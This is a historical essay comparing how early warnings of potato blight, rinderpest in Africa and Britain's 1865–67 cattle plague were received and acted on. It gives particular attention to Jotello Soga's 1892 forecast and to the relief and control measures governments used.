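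In October 1845 Sir Robert Peel, prime minister of the United Kingdom, which then included Ireland, sent a scientific commission to investigate the blight there. Its members were the chemist Lyon Playfair, the botanist John Lindley and the Irish chemist Robert Kane. They overestimated the damage, reporting that about half of the crop was lost or unfit to eat. They advised farmers to store potatoes in dry, ventilated pits and to extract starch from the spoiled ones. *Resources Box 14.2*, a teaching text on the blight, records that the leading minds of the day found neither the cause nor a cure.

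The commission's estimate of the damage was more useful than its explanation of the blight. In November the government secretly bought £100,000 worth of American maize, which it began selling from depots in the spring of 1846. Sales began roughly half a year after the blight reached Ireland and half a year before deaths rose steeply, so the warning of the 1845 shortage left enough time to respond.

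Many people disliked the maize, which recipients called "Peel's Brimstone". A history of the blight by the American Phytopathological Society describes kitchens, often miles from the villages, that served it as cooked mush. Cooking it kept people from reselling the grain on the black market, but those too weak to walk to the kitchens had to share stronger neighbours' portions.

The cause of the blight mattered for predicting the 1846 crop. Lindley blamed the cold, wet season, which implied that a normal summer would bring a healthy crop. In 1846 the clergyman Miles Berkeley, an expert on fungi, identified the mould on the plants as the probable cause, about two decades before Louis Pasteur's germ theory of disease. If he was right, diseased tubers would start the epidemic again. MykoWeb's *The Intricate Story of Late Potato Blight* explains that many doubted him because people still widely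 believed that living things could arise spontaneously from decaying matter, so the mould seemed to be a product of the rot.

American experience could have helped British officials judge whether the blight would return to Ireland. The disease had returned in the United States in 1844 and spread to more states in 1845, and Saffer and colleagues found growing alarm in American letters as farmers realised that 1843 had not been an isolated bad year. A British official who gave those letters enough weight would have planned for a second failure in Ireland. But American farmers could not have told him how large it would be, and neither could the Belgians, whose losses were smaller in the second year than in the first.

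According to the historian Lidwell-Durnin, when the 1846 crop was already failing, a writer named Niven argued that agricultural journals were a key record for understanding the blight and its possible causes.

Conditions had worsened since the previous summer. The pathogen had probably wintered in Irish tubers, so it no longer had to cross the sea. The weather favoured it again, and farmers had planted late. Grain harvests also failed across much of north-western Europe, making replacement food scarce and expensive. In Ireland and the Scottish Highlands, the surviving potatoes were barely enough to provide seed for the next year, if that.

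Peel used the crisis to repeal the Corn Laws, the duties that protected British grain from foreign competition. The repeal split his party, and he lost office in the summer of 1846. His successor, Lord John Russell, relied mainly on public works and left most of the food supply to private merchants.

*Ireland's Great Famine*, an economic history of the disaster, warns that the traditional contrast between a humane Peel and a dogmatic Russell is too simple. The harvest figures support this. Peel's purchases had to cover a loss of under a third of the potatoes, while Russell's government faced a loss of nearly nine-tenths, after a year in which poor families had used up much of what they had. Because the shortages were so different, the comparison is little help in judging which policy was better, and it's unclear whether Peel's methods would have worked on the larger scale.

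### Why the same blight killed so many more in Ireland

A million people died in Ireland, about an eighth of its population. In the rest of Europe, the death toll was a few hundred thousand at most. In the harvest and mortality figures that Vanhaute and colleagues collected from several countries, the size of the crop loss in 1845 was a poor predictor of the number of deaths.

| Country | Potatoes eaten per person per day before the blight | Fall in potato yield, 1845 | Fall in potato yield, 1846 | Fall in rye yield, 1846 | Deaths in 1847 compared with normal |
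|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.1 kg | about 30% | about 88% | about 33% (rye and wheat) | more than 3 times |
| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | no figure | 47% | 43% | about 40% higher |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | 47% | 32% higher |
| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | 50% | 30% higher |

In 1845, Belgium lost nearly three times as large a share of its potatoes as Ireland did, but deaths rose much less in Belgium. The four countries rank in the same order by potato consumption as by the rise in deaths, but four are too few to prove much, and the differences between the last three are small. A malaria epidemic in the coastal provinces also caused some of the Dutch deaths.

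Multiplying consumption by the fall in yield gives a rough measure of the food lost. In the worst year for which there is a figure, Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia each lost about half a kilogram of potatoes per person per day. Ireland lost about 1.85 kilograms, which at roughly 750 kilocalories per kilogram is about 1,400 kilocalories, more than half of an adult's daily needs. This assumes that the amount people ate fell in proportion to the harvest. Farmers also fed potatoes to pigs and kept some for seed, so part of the loss came out of those uses.

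National averages of potato consumption also don't show who was most at risk. Irish labourers and their families, two-fifths of the population, ate more than 3 kilograms a day, about one and a half times the Irish average. Flemish peasants and labourers ate 1 to 1.5 kilograms. Much of the rest of their diet was rye, so they suffered most after the rye harvest failed in 1846. Vanhaute's *So worthy an example to Ireland*, a study of Flanders, puts excess deaths in Belgium between 1846 and 1848 at 44,000, about 1% of the population, with two-thirds of them in the two Flemish provinces. Deaths more than doubled around Tielt, where families had relied on linen weaving for income and the trade was collapsing at the same time.

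Relief in Belgium began quickly. In September 1845 the government ended import duties on grain, potatoes and other foods and restricted food exports. In the spring of 1846 it bought 5.5 million kilograms of seed potatoes. Grain imports rose from 25.8 kilograms per person in 1845 to 38.4 in 1846, and food imports covered about a third of the grain deficit. The Dutch king also lifted duties on food imports in September 1845, two months before Peel's government bought its maize.

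Most Belgian relief was local. In West Flanders the share of people on the poor rolls rose from 27% in 1844 to 37% in 1847. Bruges supported nearly half its inhabitants that year with soup, coal and coupons for cheap bread. The local relief funds nearly went bankrupt and survived on subsidies, higher taxes and private donations. Irish relief also depended heavily on local taxpayers, and *Ireland's Great Famine* describes the burden on them as impossible.

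Belgian relief may not account for the whole difference, because Flanders also had an excellent grain harvest in 1847. Vanhaute lists the recovery of the grain supply alongside support from village elites and governments, and the figures are not enough to separate their effects. Belgium also started with a smaller shortage, so the same relief would have achieved less in Ireland.

The Scottish Highlands are a better test of whether dependence on potatoes was enough to cause a famine. People there ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish, and the 1846 crop fell by about 80%. Mortality rose only from late 1846 to early 1847, and the region escaped a disaster on the Irish scale. The historian Tom Devine, whose work Vanhaute and colleagues summarise, points out that earlier emigration had left the Highlands less overpopulated, and that Highlanders could more easily move to the industrial Lowlands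 for work. Exposure therefore depended on whether people could earn a living elsewhere, as well as on what they ate.

Much of Ireland's vulnerability to the blight was visible before it arrived. In 1835, eight years before the first American reports of the disease, an official inquiry into Irish poverty classed about a third of the population as poor. Even without the reports from Philadelphia, Irish officials could know how many people had only potatoes to live on.

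## Rinderpest in eastern Africa before it crossed the Zambezi, 1887–1896

Potato blight and rinderpest both killed people indirectly, by destroying what they lived on, but southern Africa had more time before rinderpest arrived. By late 1892 the disease had reached the country north of the Zambezi, and that December a veterinary surgeon employed by the Cape Colony published a forecast of what it would do to the colony's cattle. It did not cross the river until early 1896.

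### The virus and its arrival

The rinderpest virus, a close relative of the measles virus, infected cattle, buffalo and many kinds of antelope. *In Time of Plague* (Phoofolo 1999), a thesis on the disease in what is now Lesotho, describes its course. An infected ox looked healthy for about six days. It then developed a fever, a discharge from the eyes and nose, mouth sores and severe diarrhoea, and often died within six to twelve days. The virus survived only briefly outside the body, so it spread mainly through close contact between living animals.

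Rinderpest killed more than 90% of African pastoralists' cattle. Where the virus circulated all the time, however, infections could be so mild that an owner would hardly notice them, according to Anipedia's *Rinderpest*, a veterinary textbook chapter. Experience in such a region was therefore a poor guide to how the disease would affect sub-Saharan Africa, where cattle had no immunity.

Historians disagree about how rinderpest reached eastern Africa. The usual account is that the Italian army landed infected cattle from India or Arabia at Massawa, in Eritrea, in 1887, 1888 or 1889. Van Onselen, in *Reactions to Rinderpest in Southern Africa 1896-97*, gives Somaliland in 1889 instead. Anipedia lists two other possible sources: cattle that British forces drove up the Nile to Khartoum in 1884–85, and cattle that a German expedition brought from Aden and Bombay to the East African coast in late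 1889. There could have been several introductions, since the virus had entered Egypt before without spreading south.

Mack (1970), in *The Great African Cattle Plague Epidemic of the 1890's*, argues for an earlier start because the explorer Joseph Thomson saw many dead cattle in Maasai country in 1883. Anipedia rejects this. Thomson's description of the inside of a dead animal fits contagious bovine pleuropneumonia, a lung disease already widespread there, so the later date is more convincing. Dead cattle were a weak signal of rinderpest by themselves, since African herders and European travellers had seen other diseases kill large numbers of them.

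### Famine in Ethiopia and among the Maasai

Ethiopian farmers ploughed with oxen, so when their cattle died they lost their grain too. Mutowo (2001), in *Animal Diseases and Human Populations in Colonial Zimbabwe*, calls the resulting famine the greatest in recorded Ethiopian history. People ate forbidden foods, abandoned or sold their children and sold themselves into slavery. The emperor Menelik tied himself to a plough as an example to his subjects. Drought and locusts also damaged the harvests in those years, so rinderpest was not the famine's only cause.

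The Maasai, in today's Kenya and Tanzania, lived mainly on their herds. Mack writes that they starved after losing their cattle, and that a smallpox epidemic then severely reduced their numbers. Colonists who arrived soon afterwards found large areas of empty land that the Maasai had probably occupied. *Best of Intentions?* (Katzung Hokanson, 2018), a student paper on the rinderpest epidemic, reports that the historian Helge Kjekshus estimated that the cattle in the region that became German Tanganyika fell from about 4.5 million to 450,000.

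The common estimates that a third of Ethiopians and two-thirds of the Maasai died are uncertain, because nobody counted either population before or after the disaster. The Maasai figure comes from the impression of Oscar Baumann, an Austrian traveller who crossed their country in the early 1890s. Both figures also combine deaths from hunger with deaths from smallpox and other diseases. They are good evidence that a very large share of both peoples died, but they are not precise enough to distinguish a quarter from a half.

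News of the cattle deaths reached the American press. *African Cattle Plague*, a newspaper item that draws on the New York Sun, reported that an epidemic had killed millions of cattle within a year and a half, that stopping it would save thousands of lives among pastoral peoples, and that no competent person had yet reported on the nature of the disease. The item is undated, but it compares the epidemic with a plague thirty-five years earlier. If that plague was the lung disease that reached the Cape in 1853, the item dates from about 1890.

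### South to the Zambezi

Rinderpest was in Uganda by 1890 and raged across Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania in 1891. It reached Karonga, on Lake Malawi, by July 1892, and the Luapula river, in what is now Zambia, by October.

That October, an eyewitness at the south end of Lake Mweru, where the Luapula enters it, reported that rinderpest was killing wild game in enormous quantities and that "dead or dying beasts were all around". Until then he had seen no evidence that game was catching the disease. Van Onselen attributes the passage to Frederick Lugard, a British officer who had been active in Uganda, but Lugard was in London that month, campaigning for Britain to keep Uganda. He was probably passing on another traveller's report.

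The report, whoever wrote it, was bad news for anyone farther south, because ordering herders to keep their cattle at home would not stop infected buffalo from moving. Mutowo explains that these buffalo tended to wander far from their usual grazing, and that wildebeest mixed with cattle and gathered near villages at night to avoid predators. Some smaller game carried the virus without looking ill.

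Lugard's account of the cattle deaths was in print by 1893. He wrote that cattle had never died in such numbers in living memory or tradition. But he also welcomed the effect on the Maasai and other pastoral peoples, whose losses made them easier to conquer. A British reader could have taken his book as news of a convenient development in East Africa and missed the danger to the Cape.

Rinderpest's southward advance stopped at the Zambezi for about three years. The river is two or three miles wide in its lower reaches, according to Mack, and Van Onselen considers it possibly the most effective barrier to the disease's southward spread. People in the area began to call the disease "Zambezi cattle fever". No veterinary surgeon had confirmed that it was rinderpest.

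### Soga's forecast

Jotello Soga was the first South African to qualify as a veterinary surgeon. The son of a Xhosa minister and his Scottish wife, he trained in Edinburgh and in 1889 joined the Cape Colony's veterinary service, which Mack describes as the only one in Africa at the time. Davis (2022), in *Jotello Festiri Soga*, reports that Soga published two short articles on rinderpest in the Agricultural Journal of the Cape of Good Hope in 1892. A library record dates one of them, the two-page *Rinderpest*, to 29 December.

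Soga predicted that the disease would spread rapidly towards South Africa. If the colony did not take proper measures, he wrote, "more than two-thirds of Colonial cattle will succumb to its ravages". He compared it with lung-sickness and redwater, the two cattle diseases that Cape farmers feared most, and called them "simply fools to it". He recommended slaughter, backed by a strict law with a heavy penalty.

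Soga's warning was unusually complete. He identified the disease, predicted where it would spread and roughly how deadly it would be, and proposed a remedy. He wrote more than three years before anyone confirmed the diagnosis south of the Zambezi, without having seen a case from the outbreak. He worked for the government that would have to act, and he published in its agricultural journal. He omitted only a date, and over the next three years the disease did not spread as rapidly as he had expected.

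Van Onselen writes that the Cape government took few, if any, precautions despite a warning issued as early as 1892. He does not say who gave it, and his note cites only a page in *The Oxford History of South Africa*. He mentions Soga elsewhere in his notes, in connection with forced labour in Bechuanaland, but does not link him to the warning. Davis (2022) says that Soga appears to have been the first to warn that rinderpest was coming to South Africa, while Davis (2023), in *Decolonizing Veterinary History*, more cautiously calls him one of the earliest. The year and the colony match those of Soga's warning, so the neglected warning was very probably his, though someone else could have given a similar one that year.

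It is unclear why nobody acted on Soga's warning. Racial prejudice is one possible reason. South African History Online's *Jotello Festiri Soga* says that racism denied him a permanent post in the colonial government. But Davis found that Hutcheon, the head of the veterinary service, thought highly of him, and that he soon earned as much as his white colleague. Neither fact is evidence of what officials thought of his articles. Ministers might also have ignored a white veterinary surgeon who wanted strict laws against a disease still far to the north.

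### How the halt could pass for safety

Each year that the disease stayed north of the Zambezi seemed to weaken Soga's case. Rinderpest had spread from Lake Malawi to the Luapula in about three months but then did not cross the Zambezi for three years, so a reasonable observer could conclude that the river was a barrier.

The Zambezi was a barrier, but rinderpest could cross it. Suppose, for illustration, that the disease had a 5% chance of crossing in any given month. The chance of three years passing without a crossing would be about one in six, so three such years would need no special explanation. The chance of a crossing in the following year would still be about 46%. The virus was still close to the north bank, and a single infected herd could bring it over.

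In early February 1896 R. T. Coryndon came back from the Luangwa river, north of the Zambezi, and reported that the disease had crossed. Mutowo writes that Coryndon's report attracted little notice because the general opinion was that the plague would stay in the low, sickly parts of the country and spare the healthy plateau. This opinion had some basis, since many cattle diseases depend on the local climate or local insects. But rinderpest passed directly from animal to animal, and it had already killed herds in the Ethiopian highlands.

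The name "Zambezi cattle fever" made the same mistake easier because it suggested a disease local to the river valley. An official in Bulawayo still used it in his report to Cape Town on 9 March. Katzung Hokanson found a mention of "cattle sickness" in the Rhodesia Herald on 26 February, and writes that the public expected the sickness to pass.

### From Bulawayo to the Cape border in 25 days

In February 1896 a herd of missionary cattle arrived in Bulawayo, in today's Zimbabwe, from the Zambezi and was sold to buyers who took the animals in all directions. The river had held back rinderpest until people drove infected cattle across it. Local people recognised an unusual outbreak around Bulawayo on 3 March.

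On 6 March the British South Africa Company, which governed the territory, telegraphed Cape Town for advice. Hutcheon replied that the company already employed a veterinary surgeon, Charles Gray, who had found no veterinary work and was operating a telegraph. The government of the Transvaal, the Boer republic to the south, sent the Swiss veterinary surgeon Arnold Theiler, who travelled by coach for 18 hours a day for six days. He and Gray confirmed that the disease was rinderpest.

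Rinderpest had reached Palapye, in today's Botswana, by 10 March and Tuli by 16 March. On 31 March it was 16 miles north of the Cape Colony's border. Hutcheon calculated that it had moved south 500 miles in 25 days, or 20 miles a day. Mack gives a slower rate of 80 to 100 miles a week along the same road.

Either speed is close to that of an ox wagon, which covered 14 to 20 miles a day. The railway from the Cape ended in Bechuanaland, 400 miles from Bulawayo, and teams of 16 oxen hauled everything beyond there. At wagon speed, an ox infected in Bulawayo could walk 84 to 120 miles in the six days before it showed symptoms. Some drivers whose oxen began to die hitched up the survivors and hurried on towards populated districts, taking the virus with them. Theiler counted 40 abandoned wagons at one stopping place.

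Rinderpest's speed north of the Zambezi was a poor guide to its speed in the south, where a busy transport route ran straight to the Cape Colony. Cape officials could have foreseen this, because they knew the road and the wagons well. After the crossing, they had a little over three weeks' notice by telegraph.

### Slaughter, fences and inoculation

The British High Commissioner, Sir Hercules Robinson, signed an order on 9 March that allowed officials to stop cattle movements, isolate infected areas and destroy herds, including healthy animals if they thought it necessary. His powers were based on an 1881 law, so the legal basis for much of what Soga recommended had existed for eleven years when Soga wrote. But the Cape lacked staff, fences, money for compensation and an agreement with neighbouring governments.

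Otto Henning, whom Hutcheon had sent to Palapye, wanted to kill every transport ox arriving from the north. The British authorities rejected the plan and refused to fund compensation for the owners, and Mack believes this lost a good chance of stopping the disease. Hutcheon himself went north on 25 March and obtained what he wanted, but by then rinderpest was close to the Cape border.

Slaughter without compensation was against owners' interests. A farmer quoted in *Cattle and colonialism* (Glover 2021) pointed out that between two and ten in every hundred infected cattle survived, and that even two live cows were better than a hundred dead ones. He was right about his own herd, because the benefit of slaughter went to neighbours whose cattle did not catch the disease. An owner who expected to lose everything also had a reason to hide or move sick animals. Van Onselen suspects that early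 slaughter without compensation may have helped the disease to spread.

Both black and white owners resisted the slaughter of their cattle. Armed white farmers threatened veterinary surgeons. UC Davis' *Recovering the Life Story of a Black Veterinarian Who Changed History*, a profile of Soga, quotes his report that African owners had refused to let their cattle be shot and had threatened to shoot Hutcheon and him instead. Molala, a chief in Bechuanaland, asked Hutcheon whether a great doctor could "do nothing but kill". In Rhodesia the Matabele rose against the company in late March, and Katzung Hokanson argues that the killing of their cattle was a major contributing cause. The order added to their existing grievance over the land and herds they had lost to the settlers in the war of 1893.

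Soga could speak to Xhosa owners in their own language. He and his brother invited African cattle doctors to treat infected animals, and within a month all of them had died, which led many owners to accept slaughter. Van Onselen describes what may be the same trial less favourably. In his account, the government sent African representatives to Bechuanaland to see the devastation and test their remedies, but the epidemic was already declining, and some went home thinking that the remedies might have worked.

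In April 1896 the governments of the region met at Mafeking and agreed on slaughter, compensation and a double fence along their borders. There was not enough barbed wire in the country, and the wire they ordered from Europe would not arrive until October. Workers therefore built the first fences from trees and shrubs, and the disease often passed them before they were finished. The mood had changed since February, and by August the Eastern Province Herald was complaining that some people were ready "to surrender without a blow". Public hostility led the Cape to disband its national Rinderpest Commission on 1 October and give up the slaughter policy.

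The largest fence, completed in December 1896, ran 980 miles along the Orange River. It held until 24 March 1897. The leader of a wagon team had found a sack containing dried meat and a pair of bloodstained trousers. He wore the trousers without washing them, and his two leading oxen fell ill a few days after crossing the river.

Basutoland, the British protectorate that is now Lesotho, also gained time but still lost half its cattle. Van Onselen reports that restrictions on cattle movements and other measures kept rinderpest out for five months. Phoofolo dates its first, temporary appearance in the northern districts to November 1896 and its return to April 1897. The border fence caused a political crisis. The Basotho remembered that white authorities had fenced off nearby Pondoland before annexing it, and in December 1896 a son of the paramount chief led armed men to the border and stopped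 the fence's construction.

These delays were useful because scientists were working on a way to protect cattle. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch arrived in Cape Town on 1 December 1896 and began work near Kimberley. On 10 February 1897 he reported that an injection of 10 millilitres of bile, taken from an ox killed 10 to 12 days after infection, protected healthy cattle. Alexander Edington, who directed the colony's bacteriological institute, added glycerine because he thought pure bile too dangerous.

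Results in the field were erratic, supplies were short, and the government did not make inoculation compulsory. Koch read that 1,500 of 6,000 inoculated animals had died and considered this a good result, because he expected 90% of an infected herd to die without treatment. But he was defending his own method, and he compared the deaths with an assumed rate instead of an untreated group. Veterinary experts at a 1903 conference preferred serum from immune animals, and recommended Koch's pure bile over Edington's mixture where serum was unavailable.

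Theiler and his colleague Herbert Watkins-Pitchford began testing serum in October 1896, building on earlier Russian work. Scientists could have started in 1893, but they would have had to work north of the Zambezi, because they would have needed live virus and no sensible government would have brought it into a healthy colony. Building a wire fence would have been simpler. The Orange River fence was finished about eight months after the Mafeking agreement, and more than three years passed between Soga's article and the outbreak at Bulawayo.

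The Cape government spent over a million pounds on the campaign. By November 1897 rinderpest was killing game on Cecil Rhodes's estate at Cape Town.

### The losses compared with the forecast

The losses varied greatly between territories. At least in the Transvaal, the figures include cattle that officials killed as well as those that died of the disease.

| Territory | Share of cattle lost | Source and basis |
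|---|---|---|
| Matabeleland | 90% | Anipedia |
| Transkei | about 90% | Van Onselen, quoting a rough estimate |
| Transvaal | 64% | Anipedia's totals: 1.00 of 1.56 million |
| Basutoland | about half | Phoofolo |
| Natal | 46% | Anipedia |
| Cape Colony without the African territories | 35% | Van Onselen: from 1.64 to 1.06 million |

Anipedia gives cattle mortality in the Transvaal as 66.5%, but its totals work out to 64%. For the Cape, Mack cites a medical officer's count of 576,000 deaths, close to the 580,000 in Van Onselen's figures. Mack calculates the 576,000 as 38.6% of 1.6 million, but it is 36%.

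Soga's forecast appears to have been nearly double the actual loss in the main part of the colony. Including the Transkei does not make it accurate. For the Cape and the Transkei together to have lost two-thirds of their cattle, the Transkei would have needed a herd of about 2.2 million, more than the rest of the colony had.

But Soga was forecasting what would happen if the colony took no proper measures. It eventually took some, and officials believed that death rates depended heavily on how widely owners inoculated. The 90% losses in Matabeleland, where the disease struck a year before Koch's method existed, fit what he expected of an unprotected herd. The Transkei is less clear, because inoculation was available by the time the disease took hold there in 1897, though supplies were short and many people believed that Europeans had introduced the disease. Soga was about right on how deadly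 the virus would be, and if anything too cautious. No one can calculate how many cattle the fences and inoculations saved in the Cape, because no comparable district went without them.

Cattle losses predicted human deaths less well. A Cape inspector reported that the herds in his district had fallen from 4,500 to 467, a loss of about 90%, but that he could not honestly report any great distress. Van Onselen thinks this view short-sighted. Wagon charges rose to as much as ten times the normal rate, children went without milk, and scurvy appeared in one district. There were many cases of starvation in Bechuanaland, and malaria struck the Herero in South-West Africa after they lost their herds.

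There are no reports of a famine in the Cape on the scale of Ethiopia's. Some African families there had savings, and in several districts they paid the hut tax in full. Others took work on the railways, ploughed with ponies or grew crops for the first time. The Maasai had lost about as large a share of their cattle as these families, but they had fewer other ways to get food, and smallpox followed the hunger.

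## How the warning time was lost: the three cases compared

Soga's readers had more than three years' printed notice of rinderpest from a government veterinary surgeon. Nobody in fourteenth-century Venice had comparable notice of plague, and readers in Britain and Ireland had at most a few months' notice of potato blight. The table gives two lead times for each case because the first outbreak often happened long before anyone in the threatened place could have read about it.

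| | Plague | Potato blight | Rinderpest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | Summer 1338, near Issyk-Kul | 1843, around Philadelphia and New York | 1887, Eritrea (some historians prefer 1888 or 1889) |
| First written warning in the threatened place | None known before the disease reached the Black Sea | Teschemacher's account in the Gardeners' Chronicle, after the 1844 outbreak | Soga's article, 29 December 1892 |
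| Arrival | Caffa, late 1346; Constantinople, May 1347 | Eastern Ireland, early September 1845 | Around Bulawayo, by 3 March 1896 |
| Peak deaths | 1348–1350, depending on the city | 1847 | Cattle: 1896 in Matabeleland, mostly 1897 in the Cape Colony |
| Lead time from the first signal | 8–9 years | about 2 years | 7–9 years |
| Lead time from the written warning | none | under a year, possibly none | 38 months |

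Soga was writing for the Cape, which had even more than 38 months of warning. The disease came within 16 miles of the colony's border 39 months after his article, and it passed the Orange River fence after almost 51 months. Teschemacher's account was a much weaker warning, because he was explaining an American disease that he believed had come from Europe.

Plague killed people directly, so a town's deaths peaked soon after its first cases, whereas Ireland still had about a year to act after the blight arrived.

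### The stage at which each warning failed

Detection was not the main problem in any of the three cases. The people who buried the dead near Issyk-Kul carved the word for pestilence on the gravestones, American farmers noticed the rot within a season, and herders who lost nine in ten of their cattle could not have missed the deaths.

The warning of plague failed at the next stage, reporting. Merchants and churchmen could have carried news of the deaths westward, but historians have found no sign that any of them did before 1346.

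News of blight crossed the Atlantic, but people there could not tell whether it mattered to them. The cause was disputed, and blight in Pennsylvania threatened farmers in Cork only if a contagious disease, rather than bad weather, had caused it.

By the end of 1892, a member of the Cape's veterinary service had identified rinderpest, the direction it was spreading and a remedy. The government then did little or nothing for three years, so the warning failed at the decision stage.

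Each label marks only the first serious failure, because a warning that stops at one stage can't show whether the later ones would have worked. *Between Plague and Trade* (Marinković and Strunje, 2023) explains that European cities first responded to plague with sanitation, because people blamed corrupt air for infectious diseases. Venice and Florence ordered clean streets in 1348, when people were dying in the cities themselves. If a merchant's letter about the Issyk-Kul deaths had reached Venice in 1340, it would hardly have prompted a better response, since it described strangers thousands of miles away. Also, the only evidence for the reporting failure is that no letter survives, and a lost letter would leave the same gap as one nobody wrote.

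Understanding the blight mattered much more for the crop than for the food supply. The British, Belgian and Dutch governments all began relief measures without knowing what caused the rot. With a correct theory, ministers would have known to expect the disease again in 1846, but grain would have been no cheaper and relief would still have needed funding. The blight case is therefore a failure of understanding if the disaster is the loss of the potatoes, but largely a failure of decision and action if the disaster is the famine.

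Soga understood the threat from rinderpest, but the people who had to decide what to do may not have. Officials in Rhodesia were still calling it Zambezi cattle fever after it had reached Bulawayo. Governments decided to act in March and April 1896, but their action failed too. Francis Thompson, a member of the Cape parliament and the colony's commissioner against the disease, thought that slaughtering infected herds was the only useful precaution and that African resistance made it impossible. According to The Spectator of 21 November 1896, he expected less than 1% of South Africa's cattle to survive. He was far too pessimistic, since the main part of the colony kept about 65% of its cattle. He also blamed only African owners, whereas Van Onselen finds that white farmers very often spread the disease by trading and by visiting neighbours with infected herds, and that officials enforced the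 rules more strictly against Africans.

"Decision" is still the best single label for rinderpest. If workers had built at the pace of the later Orange River fence, a decision in early 1893 would have left about two and a half years to spare. An earlier fence might not have held for long either, but there would also have been time to hire the staff and raise the money that the Cape lacked in 1896.

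### Whether a remedy existed when the signal came

Even a long usable lead time helps little if nobody knows how to use it. The first organised defence against plague came 30 years after the Black Death reached the Mediterranean. Tognotti (2013), in *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*, dates the first quarantine to 1377 in Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, and the first permanent plague hospital to 1423 in Venice. Ragusa required newcomers to spend four weeks on an island or at another separate site. The Italian states went on to build what Cliff, Smallman-Raynor and Stevens (2009), in *Controlling the Geographical Spread of Infectious Disease*, call a sophisticated system of defensive quarantine, but plague still devastated Venice and Milan as late as 1630.

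Ragusa's officials knew no more about bacteria or fleas than the Venetians of 1348 had. According to *Quarantine, trade and health policies in Ragusa-Dubrovnik* (Frati, 2000), they acted mainly to protect their trade and the quality of its goods, and less because of medical theory. A useful response to plague therefore didn't require a correct explanation of it, only the knowledge that it travelled with people and goods. Europeans had learned that from three decades of recurring epidemics, and a warning in 1340 would have come before that experience.

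Farmers had no effective treatment for potato blight until the 1880s, about 40 years after the first American reports. French vine growers then began to spray Bordeaux mixture, a blend of copper sulphate and lime, against a mildew related to the blight organism, and it worked on potatoes too. An earlier warning therefore could not have helped farmers treat the Irish crop, but it could have reduced people's exposure to the crop's failure, because governments knew how to import and distribute grain.

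Inoculation against rinderpest became available in February 1897, eleven months after the disease reached Bulawayo. Davis describes how Soga brought a sick cow to Edington's mobile laboratory and helped him grow the culture Koch used to begin his work on the remedy. Soga, who had given the warning, could provide this help only after the disease had arrived.

Rinderpest is nevertheless the only one of the three cases in which governments already had a proven remedy when the first signal came. Broad's *Cattle Plague in Eighteenth-Century England* reports that the English government had eradicated the disease by compensating farmers who slaughtered infected animals. Britain used the same method in 1866, after trying almost everything else.

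### Britain's cattle plague of 1865–67

Britain also had a warning. In July 1863 John Gamgee, who ran a veterinary college in Edinburgh, convened an international congress in Hamburg, where more than a hundred veterinary surgeons discussed animal epidemics. He came home convinced that rinderpest would soon reach Britain, and said so in two letters to The Times that November. Hall reprints both in *The Cattle Plague of 1865*. The disease had infected 500,000 cattle in the Austrian dominions in fourteen years and killed 270,000. Gamgee asked what would stop a fast steamer from bringing cattle straight from a Baltic port. Members of Parliament introduced bills on cattle disease in 1863 and 1864 but withdrew both, the second because graziers, dealers and butchers opposed it.

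On 29 May 1865 the steamer Tonning docked at Hull with cattle from Revel (now Tallinn, Estonia), the first cargo of cattle to come to Britain directly from eastern Europe. Hall concludes that the animals had probably been in contact with rinderpest before they sailed, though nobody proved that they brought it. The first recorded case followed on 24 June, about nineteen months after Gamgee's letters.

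The experts did not recognise rinderpest, or cattle plague, when it reached Britain in 1865. James Simonds, a professor at the Royal Veterinary College, had toured the Continent in 1857 to investigate reports of the disease and had concluded that it was no problem for Britain. In early July 1865 he examined the organs of sick cows from a London dairy and failed to identify the disease. The owner sent her cows to market or for slaughter to limit her losses. The government did not officially call the disease cattle plague until 11 August, seven weeks after the first case.

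Hall doubts that an earlier diagnosis would have changed much. The outbreak coincided with a general election that the winners had fought on free trade, and many people thought any limit on cattle imports intolerable. Many also believed that the disease could arise spontaneously in dirty town dairies, in which case closing the ports was pointless. The Times rejected the idea that a cargo from Revel had brought the disease, and ridiculed Gamgee for wanting to kill cattle instead of curing them.

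The government's first orders allowed inspectors to slaughter diseased animals, but local authorities could choose not to act, and owners received no compensation. Many owners hid sick cattle or sold the herd before reporting the disease. Some of the inspectors were policemen, farriers or shoemakers. A royal commission appointed in September disagreed about how far to restrict cattle movements, though its members seemed to agree that slaughter should be exceptional. In November the government dropped slaughter and relied on a patchwork of local movement rules. New cases then almost doubled every four weeks.

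In February 1866 Parliament passed the Cattle Diseases Prevention Act, which was close to what Gamgee had proposed the previous summer. The Act required the slaughter of diseased animals, let local authorities kill animals that had been in contact with them, compensated owners from local taxes, and severely restricted movement and imports. Officials recorded 17,875 new cases in the week ending 23 February, 9,388 four weeks later, and 4,963 four weeks after that. The weekly figure was 679 in late June and 8 in late November. Cases had been doubling every four weeks and were now halving every four weeks, so the reproduction number (the average number of new infections caused by one infection) had fallen from above 1 to below 1. The country was free of rinderpest by September 1867.

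The Act is a more likely explanation for most of the fall than a shortage of cattle left to infect, though the movement rules already in force may have helped. Cheshire lost between half and two-thirds of its cattle by one contemporary estimate, but the same observer put the national loss at 420,000 out of 6 million, or 7%. A Victorian article on Dickens Journals Online gives a lower toll of just over 200,000 by October 1866.

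The controls on cattle plague worked even though not everyone followed them. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member asked the Home Secretary in April 1866 whether he knew that some local authorities were not slaughtering diseased cattle. He answered that he had received no specific information. *The Cattle Plague of 1865-67*, a doctoral thesis that draws on newspapers from Cheshire, Norfolk and Wiltshire, finds that local authorities, groups and individuals all failed to follow the restrictions.

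The British policy needed a compulsory national rule, money for owners, and control over imports and movement within the country. Southern African governments knew about the policy thirty years later, and Glover describes them as having "copy-pasted" it. They lacked several of these conditions. Mack attributes their poorer results to wild animals, African owners and a shortage of staff. Britain had no buffalo herds to carry the virus past a cordon, and one parliament could legislate for the whole country, whereas southern Africa's separate governments had to negotiate.

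Britain also responded only after heavy losses. Neither Gamgee's forecast nor the first seven months of the epidemic persuaded Parliament to act. When rinderpest returned in 1872 and 1877, the authorities slaughtered infected cattle without delay.

### Notice of arrival

In all these cases, the mechanism shift happened before anyone at a distance could have received a signal. Distant places had a lead time only because the long overland route from Central Asia, the Atlantic or the Zambezi slowed the disease down. Before 1865, other governments partly protected Britain. Gamgee argued that Austrian and Prussian controls would keep rinderpest out as long as Britain imported no cattle directly from farther east.

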